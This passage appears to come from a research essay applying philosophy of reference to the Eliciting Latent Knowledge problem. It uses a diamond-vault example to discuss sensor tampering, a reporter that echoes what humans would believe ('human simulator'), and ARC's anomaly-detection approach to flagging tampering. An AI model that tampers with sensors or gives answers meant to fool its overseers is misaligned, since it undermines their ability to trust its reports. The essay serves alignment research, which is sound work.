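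These results depend heavily on the weight of the belief about the monitor. If we raise only that weight, the mimic becomes the referent once the weight exceeds 4, the glass copy at 8.5, and the recording at 11. At a weight of 12, the recording scores 13 out of 21 and the stolen diamond only 8, so the recording counts as the diamond.

That alone does not make the answer "yes" in the screen case, since the recording is not on the pedestal. But if the owner's idea of being "on the pedestal" also depends mostly on what the monitor shows, the recording counts as being "on the pedestal" too, and the reporter gives the same answer as the human simulator. The glass copy doesn't depend on this assumption because it really is on the pedestal.

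An owner could reach a weight of 12 by accident. Someone who has checked the monitor twelve times since the theft has twelve beliefs of the form "it produced the picture I saw at noon". If each has a weight of 1, the recording wins the vote. This is a particular problem for Strawson's equal votes, because people have many beliefs about how a thing looked on particular occasions and few about what it is made of.

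Lewis mentions, without endorsing it, the possible safeguard of making some platitudes mandatory, so that nothing counts as the referent unless it fits them perfectly. If "it is a carbon crystal" is mandatory, the recording, the glass and the mimic fail whatever the other weights are. But the jeweller from before atomic chemistry has no belief about carbon to make mandatory. Without that row, the original and the mimic both score 5 out of 7, and the jeweller's phrase refers to neither.

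### Ignorance and error

Kripke objects that people can refer to things they know very little about. Most people who have heard of Cicero know only that he was a famous Roman orator, which is true of other Romans too. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" and still be talking about Feynman. Extra beliefs may not help identify the referent if they are circular, as when many people would say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity and that the theory is Einstein's.

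People can also be wrong about almost everything they associate with a name. The only thing many people have heard about the logician Kurt Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. The belief then fits Schmidt, but people who say "Gödel" are still talking about Gödel and are mistaken about him. In a real example, many people know Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them, and Peano credited Dedekind in a footnote.

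An error of this kind could make an honest reporter raise a false alarm. Suppose a dealer told the owner that the diamond once belonged to a queen, but the queen's diamond is in a museum. Nobody has touched the owner's stone, so it fits all six beliefs in the table and scores 10. If the beliefs about the queen have a combined weight of 5, the museum's stone scores 11 out of 15. "The diamond" then refers to the museum's stone, and the reporter would wrongly announce that the diamond is not in the vault.

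Searle replied that speakers also have beliefs about how other people use a name. Someone who knows nothing else about Einstein can still think of him as the person whom others call "Einstein". Similarly, an owner who can't tell diamond from glass can mean whatever gemologists call "diamond". This explains how people can refer to things they know little about, as long as someone else has already fixed what the word refers to. But not everyone can defer at once. Kripke argues that if we all mean by "Gödel" the man to whom people attribute the theorem, then none of us has attributed it to anyone yet.

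Strawson allowed one speaker to borrow a reference from another, as long as the borrowing ends somewhere. Kripke answers that speakers often forget or misremember where they heard a name. Someone might learn "Cicero" from people discussing the orator but think it came from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. According to Kripke, this person is still talking about the orator, because reference depends on the actual chain of communication, not on what the speaker thinks it was.

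Deference also helps a vault owner least when the owner most needs it, because the mimic passes every test that gemologists could run, and they would call it a diamond. The owner could instead defer to whoever understands the object best, but that might be the AI, and nobody yet knows how to translate its concepts.

Another reply, causal descriptivism, puts the chain into the description. On this view, speakers think of Gödel as, roughly, the person at the origin of the chain through which they got the name. The Ramsey–Lewis method allows this. *Lewis on meaning and fundamental O-terms* gives the example of a theory that includes the sentence "Aristotle stands at the causal origin of our use of the name 'Aristotle'". The belief about Monday plays the same role for the diamond. If we raise that belief's weight from 2 to 4, the owner's stone scores 12 against the museum's 11, and the false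 alarm disappears. The original also scores highest in the swap case.

Causal descriptivism preserves the descriptive standard. Kripke credits Robert Nozick with the observation that any correct theory of reference can be turned into a description, as long as the theory does not itself use the notion of reference. The description is just "whatever meets the conditions in that theory". So causal descriptivism is hard to refute, but causation now mostly determines the referent, and an account of the right causal connection would have to come first.

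### Matching whole patterns of inference

Inferential-role semantics is the view that a concept gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. People infer from "that is a diamond" that it will scratch sapphire, from "the monitor shows a diamond" that a diamond is in the vault, and from "a thief took it" that the pedestal is empty. In the strict version, a variable in a machine's model translates a human concept only if it takes part in all the same inferences.

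To find such a variable, one would draw the human concepts as nodes, with links for the inferences between them, and do the same for the machine's variables. One would then look for a map f from human concepts to machine variables that preserves every link. If links are probabilities, the requirement for every pair of concepts A and B is:

P(B | A) for the human = P(f(B) | f(A)) for the machine

*How to Define Theoretical Terms* applies a similar idea to an ordinary machine. Suppose engineers know only rules of the form "in state 1, this input leads to state 2 and that output". When they later learn how the machine works inside, they look for physical states that obey these rules. If only one set of states does, the rules were about those states.

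A better world model should contain different inferences, which is a problem for strict matching. Someone who has never thought about hacked cameras confidently infers "a diamond is there" from "the monitor shows a diamond". In a predictor that models hacking, this inference is weaker, so the predictor's variable for the diamond does not match the human concept exactly. A variable for the owner's beliefs about the diamond would match better, because it follows the monitor just as those beliefs do. So if the predictor models the owner at all, strict matching favours the human simulator.

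We could accept an approximate match, but we would then have to decide which inferences matter most. This is the same weighting problem we had with beliefs.

Strict matching also leads to holism, the view that any change in a person's beliefs changes the meaning of every connected word. An owner who learns that diamonds can burn would then mean something new by "diamond", and two people who disagree about whether diamonds burn would not be talking about quite the same thing. Lewis noted in 1970 that if a scientific term always takes its meaning from the latest version of a theory, the meaning keeps changing without anyone noticing, but if it takes its meaning from the original version, a historian of physics knows more about the meaning of "electron" than a physicist does. He hoped the truth lay in between but did not know what that position would look like.

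Holism is a less serious problem for translation than it sounds, because a referent can stay the same when a meaning changes. A new belief changes the referent only if it changes which candidate scores highest. For example, if the owner gives the new belief about burning a weight of 1, the stolen diamond's score goes from 8 out of 10 to 9 out of 11, which is still higher than the scores of the recording and the glass.

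### Newman's objection

The Ramsey–Lewis method replaces one or a few words with variables and keeps the rest. People who accept inferential-role semantics may be tempted to replace every word, leaving only the pattern of relations among them. A language model might seem to make this practical. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that such a model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions, on the idea that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Perhaps one could match this pattern of words to a pattern in the world.

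In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman showed why a pattern is not enough. Russell had claimed that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning we know that some relation R arranges things in a certain pattern W, but not what R is. Newman replied that for any collection of the right number of objects, whatever they are, some relation arranges them in W. Demopoulos and Friedman conclude in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that, on Russell's view, the only thing left to discover about the world is how many things it contains.

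For example, suppose the human model links "diamond" to "picture", "weight" and "sparkle", but doesn't link those three to each other. Any four variables in the machine's model can be made to fit this pattern, such as the temperature of a pump and the voltages on three wires. If we define R as the relation that holds between the temperature and each voltage, and between nothing else, the four variables have the right pattern, with the pump's temperature in the place of "diamond". In a model with 1,000 variables, there are nearly a trillion ways to choose four variables and assign them to the concepts, and all of them fit the pattern. The scrambled dictionaries at least kept each word's referent consistent with the others, but here there is no normal dictionary to start from.

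Newman had an answer to the objection that R is only a list of pairs and not a real relation. If we label the pump with a Latin letter and the three wires with Greek letters, R is the real relation of having labels from different alphabets. Newman thought the only way to rule out such relations was to say that some relations are more important than others as a basic fact about the world, which he considered absurd.

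A better reply keeps the meanings of some words fixed. Sebastian Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that the trivial result follows if we replace every non-logical word with a variable. On another reading of Russell, people know the structure of the relations between objects but not which objects they are, and this knowledge is far from trivial. In the example, we could require R to mean that one variable influences another in the predictor's actual computation. The pump and the wires would then almost certainly fail. But if people can build new variables from any combination of the network's activations, much of the freedom returns, as Sutter and colleagues found with their flexible maps.

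Lewis had always kept the meanings of the old words fixed, including words that also apply to things people cannot observe. "Is bigger than", for example, means the same thing for cats and atoms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* reports that Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, later answered Newman in a similar way. If a word like "extended" keeps its meaning when it applies to things nobody can see, a structure has to get more right than the number of objects. Demopoulos disagreed, arguing that such a theory still has no content beyond its observable consequences and the number of things in the world.

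For the vault, much depends on which words stay fixed. Words for sensor readings are the easiest to fix, because the predictor outputs the footage directly. But if those are the only fixed words, then, as Demopoulos and Friedman concluded about Russell, all theories with the same observable consequences are equally true. The owner's false belief in the screen case would then count as true, as it did in Putnam's argument.

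The owner therefore needs the referents of "carbon", "pedestal" and "scratch" to stay fixed too. People could apply the Ramsey–Lewis method to those words, using their beliefs about carbon and pedestals, but each application uses other words that already have referents. Some words must have got their referents in another way, perhaps because people have handled pedestals and scratched things.

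## Reference fixed by causal contact and hidden structure

People handled diamonds for centuries before anyone knew what diamonds are made of. According to the causal theory of reference, this kind of contact fixes what "diamond" refers to, and can do so even when people have few or mistaken beliefs about diamonds. The theory gives one account of names for individual things and another of words for kinds of thing, and the owner of the vault needs both.

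### How a name keeps its referent

In Kripke's account, a chain of speakers connects anyone who uses the name "Feynman" to Feynman himself. Such a chain works roughly like this:

1. Someone gives a thing a name, either by pointing to it or by describing it. Le Verrier may have named Neptune by description, as the planet that disturbed the orbits of certain other planets, before anyone had seen it.
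2. Other people pick up the name and pass it on.
3. Each of them intends to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for.

The third condition is needed because a causal chain alone does not fix reference. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, a causal chain runs from the emperor to your use of the name, but you are not talking about the emperor. A chain may also run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, though the children probably don't refer to him.

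Kripke called this a better picture than the descriptive one but didn't claim it was a finished theory. It assumes that people can intend to keep a word's referent the same, so it doesn't explain reference in simpler terms. Anyone who applies the picture to a machine therefore has to find something that replaces that intention, or argue that no replacement is needed.

### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, developed a similar account of words for natural kinds, which are classes such as water and gold whose members share an underlying structure. He imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like Earth and where some people speak English. Its lakes and seas contain, instead of H₂O, a liquid whose long chemical formula Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and at normal temperatures and pressures nobody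 can tell it from water without a chemical analysis. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same thing on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

Putnam then moves the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have done the analysis. Oscar₁ lives on Earth, and Oscar₂ is his exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and thoughts, including the same beliefs about the liquid he calls "water". Yet according to Putnam, Oscar₁'s word already applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as the same words did in 1950. He concludes that meanings "just ain't in the head", because a speaker's state of mind doesn't determine what a word applies to.

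Most philosophers of language have shared this judgement, although surveys of ordinary speakers have since tested it. A defender of the descriptive standard could add "it is the stuff in the lakes around here" to each Oscar's beliefs, but the samples in those lakes would still determine what else counts as water.

Putnam explains how samples do this. Suppose someone points to a glass and says "this liquid is water". The speaker presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around here have called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the speaker takes the definition back. Otherwise, for any x:

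x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as this

Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of science, and later work can overturn the answer. So people in 1750 could use the word "water" correctly most of the time and still be wrong about a bottle of XYZ. "This" also refers to the liquid actually in the glass. If XYZ had filled Earth's lakes instead, people would have used "water" for a different liquid from the one we call water.

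A speaker can use a word without having handled samples or being able to recognise them. Putnam can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applies only to elms, because other people in his community can tell them apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Searle also thought that speakers defer to one another, but he put the deference into each speaker's beliefs, while Putnam treats it as a fact about how the community works. In 1750, though, there were no experts to defer to, so only the samples could have given the two Oscars' words different referents.

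### Applying the rule to the vault

Under this rule, something is a diamond if and only if it has the underlying structure that explains the visible properties of most of the stones people have called "diamonds". Kripke includes a similar "almost all" in his account of gold, so a few pieces of fool's gold among the original samples don't change what "gold" refers to.

A translator could apply the rule to a machine's world model by locating the stones that people have named, finding the structure in the model that explains why those stones are hard and sparkling, and checking whether the object on the pedestal has that structure. The people don't need to know anything about carbon. The rule also provides the kind of criterion that the Game of Life example lacked. In nearly all the cases where the people of the grid called something "D", a certain pattern of five live cells produced the changes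 they saw, so "D" refers to that pattern, and a contraption that merely shifts the totals is not a D.

The rule covers only the kind. The owner's own stone needs a separate history, which began when someone singled out that stone and called it "the diamond" or "Grandmother's diamond". The two histories give different answers:

| Case | Is there a diamond on the pedestal? | Is it the owner's stone? |
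|---|---|---|
| The screen | No | No |
| The glass copy | No | No |
| The swap | Yes | No |
| The rebuild | Yes | The naming doesn't settle it |
| The mimic | No | No |

A stone grown in a laboratory also counts as a diamond, whatever the law requires a seller to call it, because it has the same carbon lattice as the samples.

The causal account's main advantage over the descriptive standard is that it excludes the mimic even for the jeweller from before atomic chemistry. On this account, the jeweller's word already excluded the mimic because the stones in the shop were carbon crystals. Putnam discusses a very similar case, in which an electron microscope reveals that an apparent lemon is a machine. He says it would be a lemon only in an "extremely deviant" sense of the word.

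Someone might object that it is odd to call the jeweller's judgement wrong when the jeweller could never have found this out. Putnam answers with the example of a piece of metal that Archimedes would have taken for gold. If someone had run the right experiments in front of Archimedes, the metal would have behaved differently from the rest of his gold, and he would have begun to doubt it. This answer doesn't help much with a mimic that passes every test people can run. That case needs Putnam's blunter reply that some things are surely true even though nobody can ever verify them. Anyone who rejects that reply has little reason to accept what the rule implies about the mimic.

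In the rebuild, the causal account helps no more with the individual stone than the descriptive one did. The causal chain leads back to one particular stone on the day it was named, but it doesn't determine which changes that stone can survive. Kripke holds that a table could not have had a different origin, but this leaves open whether the table could later survive having all its atoms replaced.

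### Which kind did people name?

Any sample belongs to many kinds. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny give the example of an echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. If someone points to an echidna and introduces a word, something has to determine which of these kinds the word names. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker must name the sample *as* an echidna or *as* a mammal.

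The stones that people have called diamonds are all carbon, all gems and all crystals. Until laboratories began to make them, they had also all formed in nature. And they contain about 99% carbon-12 and 1% carbon-13, which is the usual mix of the two stable forms of carbon. The choice among these kinds changes the verdicts:

| Kind that "diamond" might name | Laboratory-grown stone | Stone rebuilt in pure carbon-12 | Natural graphite | Mimic |
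|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the machines are carbon |
| Carbon in a diamond lattice | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| That lattice with the usual isotope mix | Yes | No | No | No |
| Carbon crystal formed in nature | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hard, clear stone that people cut and wear | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Requiring the structure to explain the visible properties rules out some of these candidates. Graphite is carbon too, but it is soft and grey, so carbon alone doesn't explain hardness and sparkle. The isotope mix barely affects either property. But which candidates are ruled out depends on which properties need explaining. Putnam says that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Usually the important properties are what a thing is made of and how its parts fit together,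 but not always, and people who use XYZ as water may call it "water". By the same reasoning, a workshop that only needs the mimic to cut could call it a diamond.

Another reply, proposed by P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher in 2000, adds negative examples. They associate a kind term with a range of samples and a range of foils, things the term does not apply to. If people call diamonds "diamonds" and refuse to call graphite or quartz by that name, the word can't refer to carbon in general or to crystals in general. But foils can distinguish two candidate referents only if people have encountered something that belongs to one and not the other. Nobody had a stone of pure carbon-12 to accept or reject when the word came into use, so foils couldn't settle whether the word applied to one.

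Devitt and Sterelny's own reply is a hybrid theory, on which someone who names a kind must have causal contact with a sample and also think of it under a description, such as "a mineral", that is true and not trivial. Putnam does something similar when he says "this *liquid* is water". This requires far fewer true beliefs than the descriptive standard does, and none of them needs to identify diamonds by itself. But the hybrid theory still has a smaller version of the old problem, because someone has to determine which description counts. If the jeweller thinks of the samples as minerals, the mimic is excluded, but it may be included if the jeweller thinks of them only as things to set in rings.

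The same difficulty arises for the individual stone. According to *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, Sterelny originally raised it at three points, including whether a speaker who points at something names an individual or a property. When the owner's grandmother first pointed to the stone and said "this is my diamond", her pointing alone didn't determine whether she meant the stone or its kind. Even if she clearly meant an individual, she was pointing at a stone, at the collection of atoms that made it up, and at the same stone minus one surface atom. The stone may survive the rebuild, but the original collection of atoms is no longer on the pedestal. Her interest in an heirloom may well make the stone the referent, in which case her intentions and her causal contact fix the referent together.

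### When the samples have two structures, or none

The rule assumes that most of the samples share one structure, which turned out to be false for jade. Some stones people call "jade" are jadeite, a compound of sodium and aluminium, while others are nephrite, which has much the same texture but contains calcium, magnesium and iron. Putnam accepts that both are jade, and says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water.

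The mimic's status therefore depends on how common mimics have been. A single mimic is an impostor, but if half the stones people have ever called diamonds were mimics, there would be two kinds of diamond, and the reporter should answer "yes" when a mimic is on the pedestal. Kripke says if a sample turns out badly mixed, people may decide there are two kinds, or they may drop the word. Neither he nor Putnam gives a proportion at which an impostor becomes a second kind, so a reporter would need some other rule for, say, a 90/10 mixture.

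Other words, such as "safe", may not name a natural kind. One vault is safe because it has a thick door, another because it has guards, and a third because nobody knows where it is. It is hard to see what hidden structure they share. Putnam allows for such cases, noting that the clear cases of some diseases share only their symptoms. When there is no common structure, the word applies to whatever has enough of the superficial characteristics.

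That fallback is risky here because a thief can fake superficial characteristics. If "safe" applies to any vault that looks the way safe vaults usually look, then the vault with the screen is safe. It may be better to treat "safe" as what Putnam calls a one-criterion word, like "hunter", which means one who hunts. "Safe" would then mean something like "unlikely to suffer harm or theft", but we would still need to fix the referents of "harm" and "theft", either of which may be just as hard.

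The people we call happy may share one brain state, or there may be two or more such states, just as "jade" covers two minerals. Even if they share one, "happy" might not refer to it. Kripke argues that heat could exist without anyone being able to feel it, but pain could not exist without being felt as pain. If happiness is like pain in this respect, a machine that checked only for the brain state could be checking for the wrong thing.

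### When a name drifts

In 1973, Gareth Evans described a name that changed its referent without anyone intending it to. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. We now use the name for the island, although a simple reading of Kripke's picture implies that it still refers to the mainland, because Polo and the people who learned the name from him meant to follow existing usage.

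One remedy is to count later contact as well as the first naming. Following Devitt and Sterelny, *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes the causal-historical view as the view that an initial dubbing and probably later "groundings" fix a term's reference. For centuries, people have looked at the island, landed on it and called it "Madagascar". These groundings now far outnumber whatever links the name to the mainland.

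This handles Madagascar well, but it creates a problem for the vault. Suppose a thief leaves the glass copy, and for fifty years the family takes it out every Christmas and calls it "Grandmother's diamond". Eventually the name will have more groundings in the glass than in the original stone. It may then refer to the copy, and a reporter's output "Grandmother's diamond is in the vault" would be true. Repetition would have made a mistake correct, much as repeated glances at the monitor could outweigh everything else the owner believed. The owner can avoid the worst of this by tying the question to a date, and asking whether the object on the pedestal is the one that was there on Monday.

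### Inherited reference in machines

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, extend the causal theory to AI. Their main example is an invented credit-scoring network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness, but she can't find out from the arithmetic inside the network. SmartCredit's designers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored, and with different training data the same program might have ended up predicting people's politics or favourite films. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the output is about credit risk because of this causal history.

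They take Kripke's theory and remove the parts that apply only to people. In place of a naming ceremony, they look for a more abstract kind of "anchoring" that a network could have. For names, they propose that a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training, regardless of the system's intentions or the information's accuracy.

Language models have a simpler route to reference. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that a model learns from words with long histories of use, rather than mere shapes. Those histories may be enough for the model's word "Peano" to refer to Peano, as they are for a student who has read one unreliable web page about him. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, compare models to photocopiers. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty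 copier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended anything by it. They argue that even a new sentence can inherit its meaning this way. For example, a program might replace the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data, producing the false but meaningful sentence "Plato was born in 1564".

Lederman and Mahowald also found a limit to this idea. Models can make up new names for new things, and a new name has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. They think such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs and intentions. The limit also matters for a predictor, which may track things that no language has a word for.

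Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models inherit reference. They agree with much of the causal theory but insist on Kripke's third condition, that a speaker must intend to keep the referent. In their view, models have no such intentions, even implicit ones, because training gives them information only about which tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) tend to follow which. They also object that a single token sequence can have many sources, as with the name Muhammad, which millions of people share. Suppose a famous boxer is the dominant source of the name in the training data. If models inherited reference from that source, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

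The objection about Muhammad works against a theory that assigns one source to each string of letters, but it is weaker against one that looks at what the model computes in context. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that models distinguish Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee holds that models don't refer as people do but may have a derivative kind of reference. On this view, people's dealings with the world leave patterns in language, and training turns these patterns into stable numerical structures that affect what the model does. Rhee accepts that a chain of use can connect a word to its referent, but adds that the chain doesn't explain how a model selects the right associations for each context.

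Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer another argument, similar to Twin Earth. They imagine that the people who wrote the training text had spoken a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, the model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs. They conclude that, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald's claim, the model's outputs are not causally sensitive to whether anyone could understand them. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the model's words lack referents. The two Oscars would also have said the same things, and on Putnam's account their words still referred to different liquids.

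The dispute has limited bearing on the vault case, because on either view the reporter's use of the word "diamond" doesn't identify the part of the predictor that tracks the stone. Suppose that reference is inherited and that the reporter's word refers to diamonds. If a human simulator says "the diamond is on the pedestal" in the screen case, its statement is then false. The Gödelizer's statement is false too, since it can no longer choose its own meaning for the word. This is the sort of constraint that Lewis wanted, but it doesn't make training any less likely to produce the bad reporters. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right instead, the owner can still read the answers as English and ask whether they are true on that reading.

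### Watching a concept form

One proposal tries to find that part by following the predictor's history. If a name refers to Neptune partly because of how astronomers introduced it, researchers who see only a finished network are missing useful evidence. They could instead watch the network during training, note when each new concept first forms, and follow it from there. Planning the order of the training data would help, because researchers who know that the next batch will teach the network to recognise cats can look for a new cat-recognising circuit while it forms.

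The proposal also includes a way to train the reporter. For each part of the predictor, the reporter would receive:

- its current weights and activations
- its earlier states, with the reporter's earlier interpretations of them
- the training data from just before, during and after that point

Experts in reading networks would grade the reporter's interpretations. Ideally, researchers would understand the network fully while it is small and keep up as it grows, so they would never have to interpret a huge finished network from scratch. The reporter would probably copy any systematic mistakes the experts made, and a sudden reorganisation of the network's concepts could break the continuity of the record.

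The comparison with naming also has a weak point. Speakers keep a name's referent stable partly because they intend to, but in ordinary training no one intends to keep a circuit responding to the same thing. A circuit that first formed in response to diamonds might later respond to anything shiny, and its history would then mislead researchers just as the early history of "Madagascar" would mislead a sailor. Researchers would therefore have to keep testing the circuit after it forms.

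The birth record also faces the qua problem. If every early training example with a diamond in the room also has a diamond in the picture, a circuit that forms on those examples might track either one. Researchers could add early examples with glass stones and screens that play recordings, with extra sensors that let the predictor detect the difference. That would separate the diamond from its picture in the cases they included, but not in cases they could not build or recognise.

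## Reference to the usual cause of a pattern of observations

Long before people could explain why, they noticed that some stones are hard, clear and sparkling all at once, and that a diamond on a pedestal looks the same from one day to the next. Something in the world normally causes such regularities. ARC's working answer is that a concept refers to that normal cause, and that a new case counts only if the same cause produces the pattern there. Putnam's rule for natural kinds requires only that a new sample have the right structure, while ARC's standard also depends on how the sample came to have that structure.

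### The expected history and its look-alikes

Christiano and colleagues set out the idea in an appendix to the 2021 report. Someone who watches footage of healthy, happy people has a simple story in mind, in which the people stayed safe and carried on with their lives while a working camera recorded them. Other histories would produce the same footage. The camera may be pointing at a moving picture, the people may be automata or actors, or tiny computers may control some of their neurons. Each of these histories requires somebody to do extra work. A moving picture could show anything, so it shows an ordinary afternoon only if someone made it do so.

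A reporter therefore has to distinguish the expected history from all the others, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. If the real explanation involves technology that people couldn't understand, Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer "it happened by chance", as long as the reporter doesn't endorse the expected history.

In their chair example, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing fields. Someone asks it whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's model stays the same for a minute, but it should still say yes, because "it's the same chair" is how people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05. If someone secretly swapped the chair during that minute, or replaced it piece by piece, that explanation is false. The chair looks the same because someone chose parts that match. Christiano and colleagues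 don't much mind whether we call the chair rebuilt piece by piece "the same", provided the reporter doesn't say that nothing happened to it.

The approach even gives sensible answers about a concept from a false theory. People who believe in miasma, or bad air, use it to explain why ten guests at a party all catch the flu. A virus produces such clusters, so the reporter should say that miasma was present. But if a poisoner with the guest list had caused the same pattern of illness, it should say that miasma was absent. Christiano and colleagues offer these answers only as what they would intuitively want, and the boundaries are fuzzier than in the chair case.

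The strawberry assembled from scratch, whose status was left open in 2021, has a clear enough history. A picked strawberry has its properties because it grew on a strawberry plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The explanation for the assembled strawberry's properties stops almost immediately, at something like "the atoms happened to come together that way".

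### Two sensors and a glider

All of these verdicts rely on "the reason" for a pattern, which the 2021 report didn't define. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, by the Alignment Research Center, gives an example in which scientists observe a Game of Life grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they fired independently, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps. The scientists see this on 0.01% of timesteps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and they call it a glider, though they don't know its cell pattern.

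They then train a model to predict the sensor readings. Suppose the model fills a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps and reads off the two sensors. To find the glider, ARC looks for an argument about this computation that explains why A–B patterns are so common. The argument can be a proof or what ARC calls a heuristic argument, which estimates a probability by treating things as independent unless there is a specific reason not to.

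1. The simplest argument treats every cell as independent. It puts the share of live cells at 5% after one step and about 0.75% after two, and the share then keeps collapsing. Since it also treats the sensors as independent, it predicts A–B patterns at the 0.0001% rate and explains none of the excess.
2. A better argument adds a specific chain of events. With a probability of about 0.004% per cell, the five cells of a glider appear in the starting grid. Most other cells are dead, so the glider's path is probably clear. If it is on the right diagonal, the rules carry it through A and then, 100 steps later, through B.

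The second argument predicts a rate of about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for independent sensors but less than half the rate the scientists observe. ARC doesn't refine the argument further, but notes that it would be easy to improve, for instance by counting gliders that form later.

To check a new A–B pattern, the scientists look at what happened inside the model when it occurred. If the five cells appeared and nothing disturbed them, the argument covers the pattern, and the scientists count it as a glider. If A and B fired by coincidence, the argument doesn't cover it. The search for an explanation would therefore supply the cell pattern that the 2021 version left unspecified, without anyone having to inspect and understand the five cells. But this argument has only two easily checked parts. ARC is hopeful, but not certain, that one can also ask whether a heuristic argument covers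 a particular case in general.

### How rare a cause can be and still count

A fuller argument would list several causes of A–B patterns. ARC's illustrative figures are 0.004% of timesteps for gliders, 0.0001% for coincidences, and 0.000001% for an "acorn", a small pattern that expands and happens to set off both sensors. If the detector counted a new case whenever any listed cause produced it, it would accept nearly everything. Coincidences are easy to exclude because they add nothing to the correlation between A and B. Acorns do add to it, and the possibility that a machine inside the game is trying to fool the scientists also adds a tiny amount.

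ARC deals with this by having the scientists set a threshold that requires gliders to explain at least 99.9% of the correlation in the training data. They flag a new case if any argument that meets the threshold fails to cover it. Suppose gliders explain 99.99% of the correlation and acorns the other 0.01%. An argument that leaves out acorns still meets the threshold, so the scientists flag an acorn. They don't flag a glider, because no argument can meet the threshold without including gliders.

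The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in 2022, gives a similar rule for the diamond. Suppose there are N separate reasons why the diamond can appear safe on camera, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. Let ε be a small number, chosen to be larger than the share of all the bad reasons put together, such as tampering and fakes. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if:

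(sum of p_k for the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

A new case passes only if every plausibly good set of reasons includes the one that explains that case. When the reasons are separate, this means that reason must account for more than a fraction ε of the training cases.

This rule sets the proportion that Kripke and Putnam left open for mixed samples. If 10% of the stones in the training data were mimics and ε were 0.1%, no permitted explanation could leave the mimics out, so they would count as diamonds. Tampering would also count as normal if the training data contained more of it than people realised. The rule also treats rare good reasons the same as rare bad ones. Christiano gives the extreme example of a billion equally common kinds of object permanence with ε at one in a billion. Any one of them could be left out, so an ordinary case would be flagged. He considers these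 false alarms mild and manageable.

### Gliders with an unusual history

Glider guns cause worse false alarms. A glider gun is a pattern that keeps emitting gliders, and if one formed by chance, it could send a series of them through A and B. We would naturally say that gliders caused those readings. But the scientists argued that gliders form at random in the starting grid, and these came from a gun, so the method flags them as anomalies, even though the scientists wanted it to detect gliders. They could add labelled examples of guns to the training data, but guns might appear only in worlds with AI systems that could also tamper with the sensors, and then nobody could trust the labels.

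A new defence creates the same problem in the vault. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, the diamond usually looked safe because nobody tried to take it. An AI that stops a robber in a new way then looks as suspicious as one that hacks the camera. Vaniver, a commenter on the 2022 post, objected that in the typical important case, people want something done for unusual reasons. Another critic imagines a robber who sends in nanobots to take the diamond. The AI destroys them with its own nanobots, and the diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. It is hard to see how "the usual reason" could include this defence but exclude a hacked camera.

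ARC proposes looking for the latest common cause of the sensor readings. However a glider forms, its passage is the last thing that both readings depend on. In the vault, the two sensors could be a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or the AI fights off a robber, the diamond is safe, and that causes both readings. Tampering affects the sensors by a route that doesn't depend on the diamond being safe.

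To apply this, Alignment Research Center researchers would consider only explanations that explain the correlation between the sensors in training, why the camera looks right in the new case, and why the plate looks right in the new case. They would flag the case if any such explanation fails to explain why the camera and plate agree. If a robber tampers with both sensors, an explanation can account for each reading separately and leave out any link between tampering and agreement, because the training correlation never needed that link. If a defence succeeds, any explanation of either reading has to say that the defence kept the diamond safe. The explanation of the training correlation already has to say that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, so together they explain the agreement in the new case.

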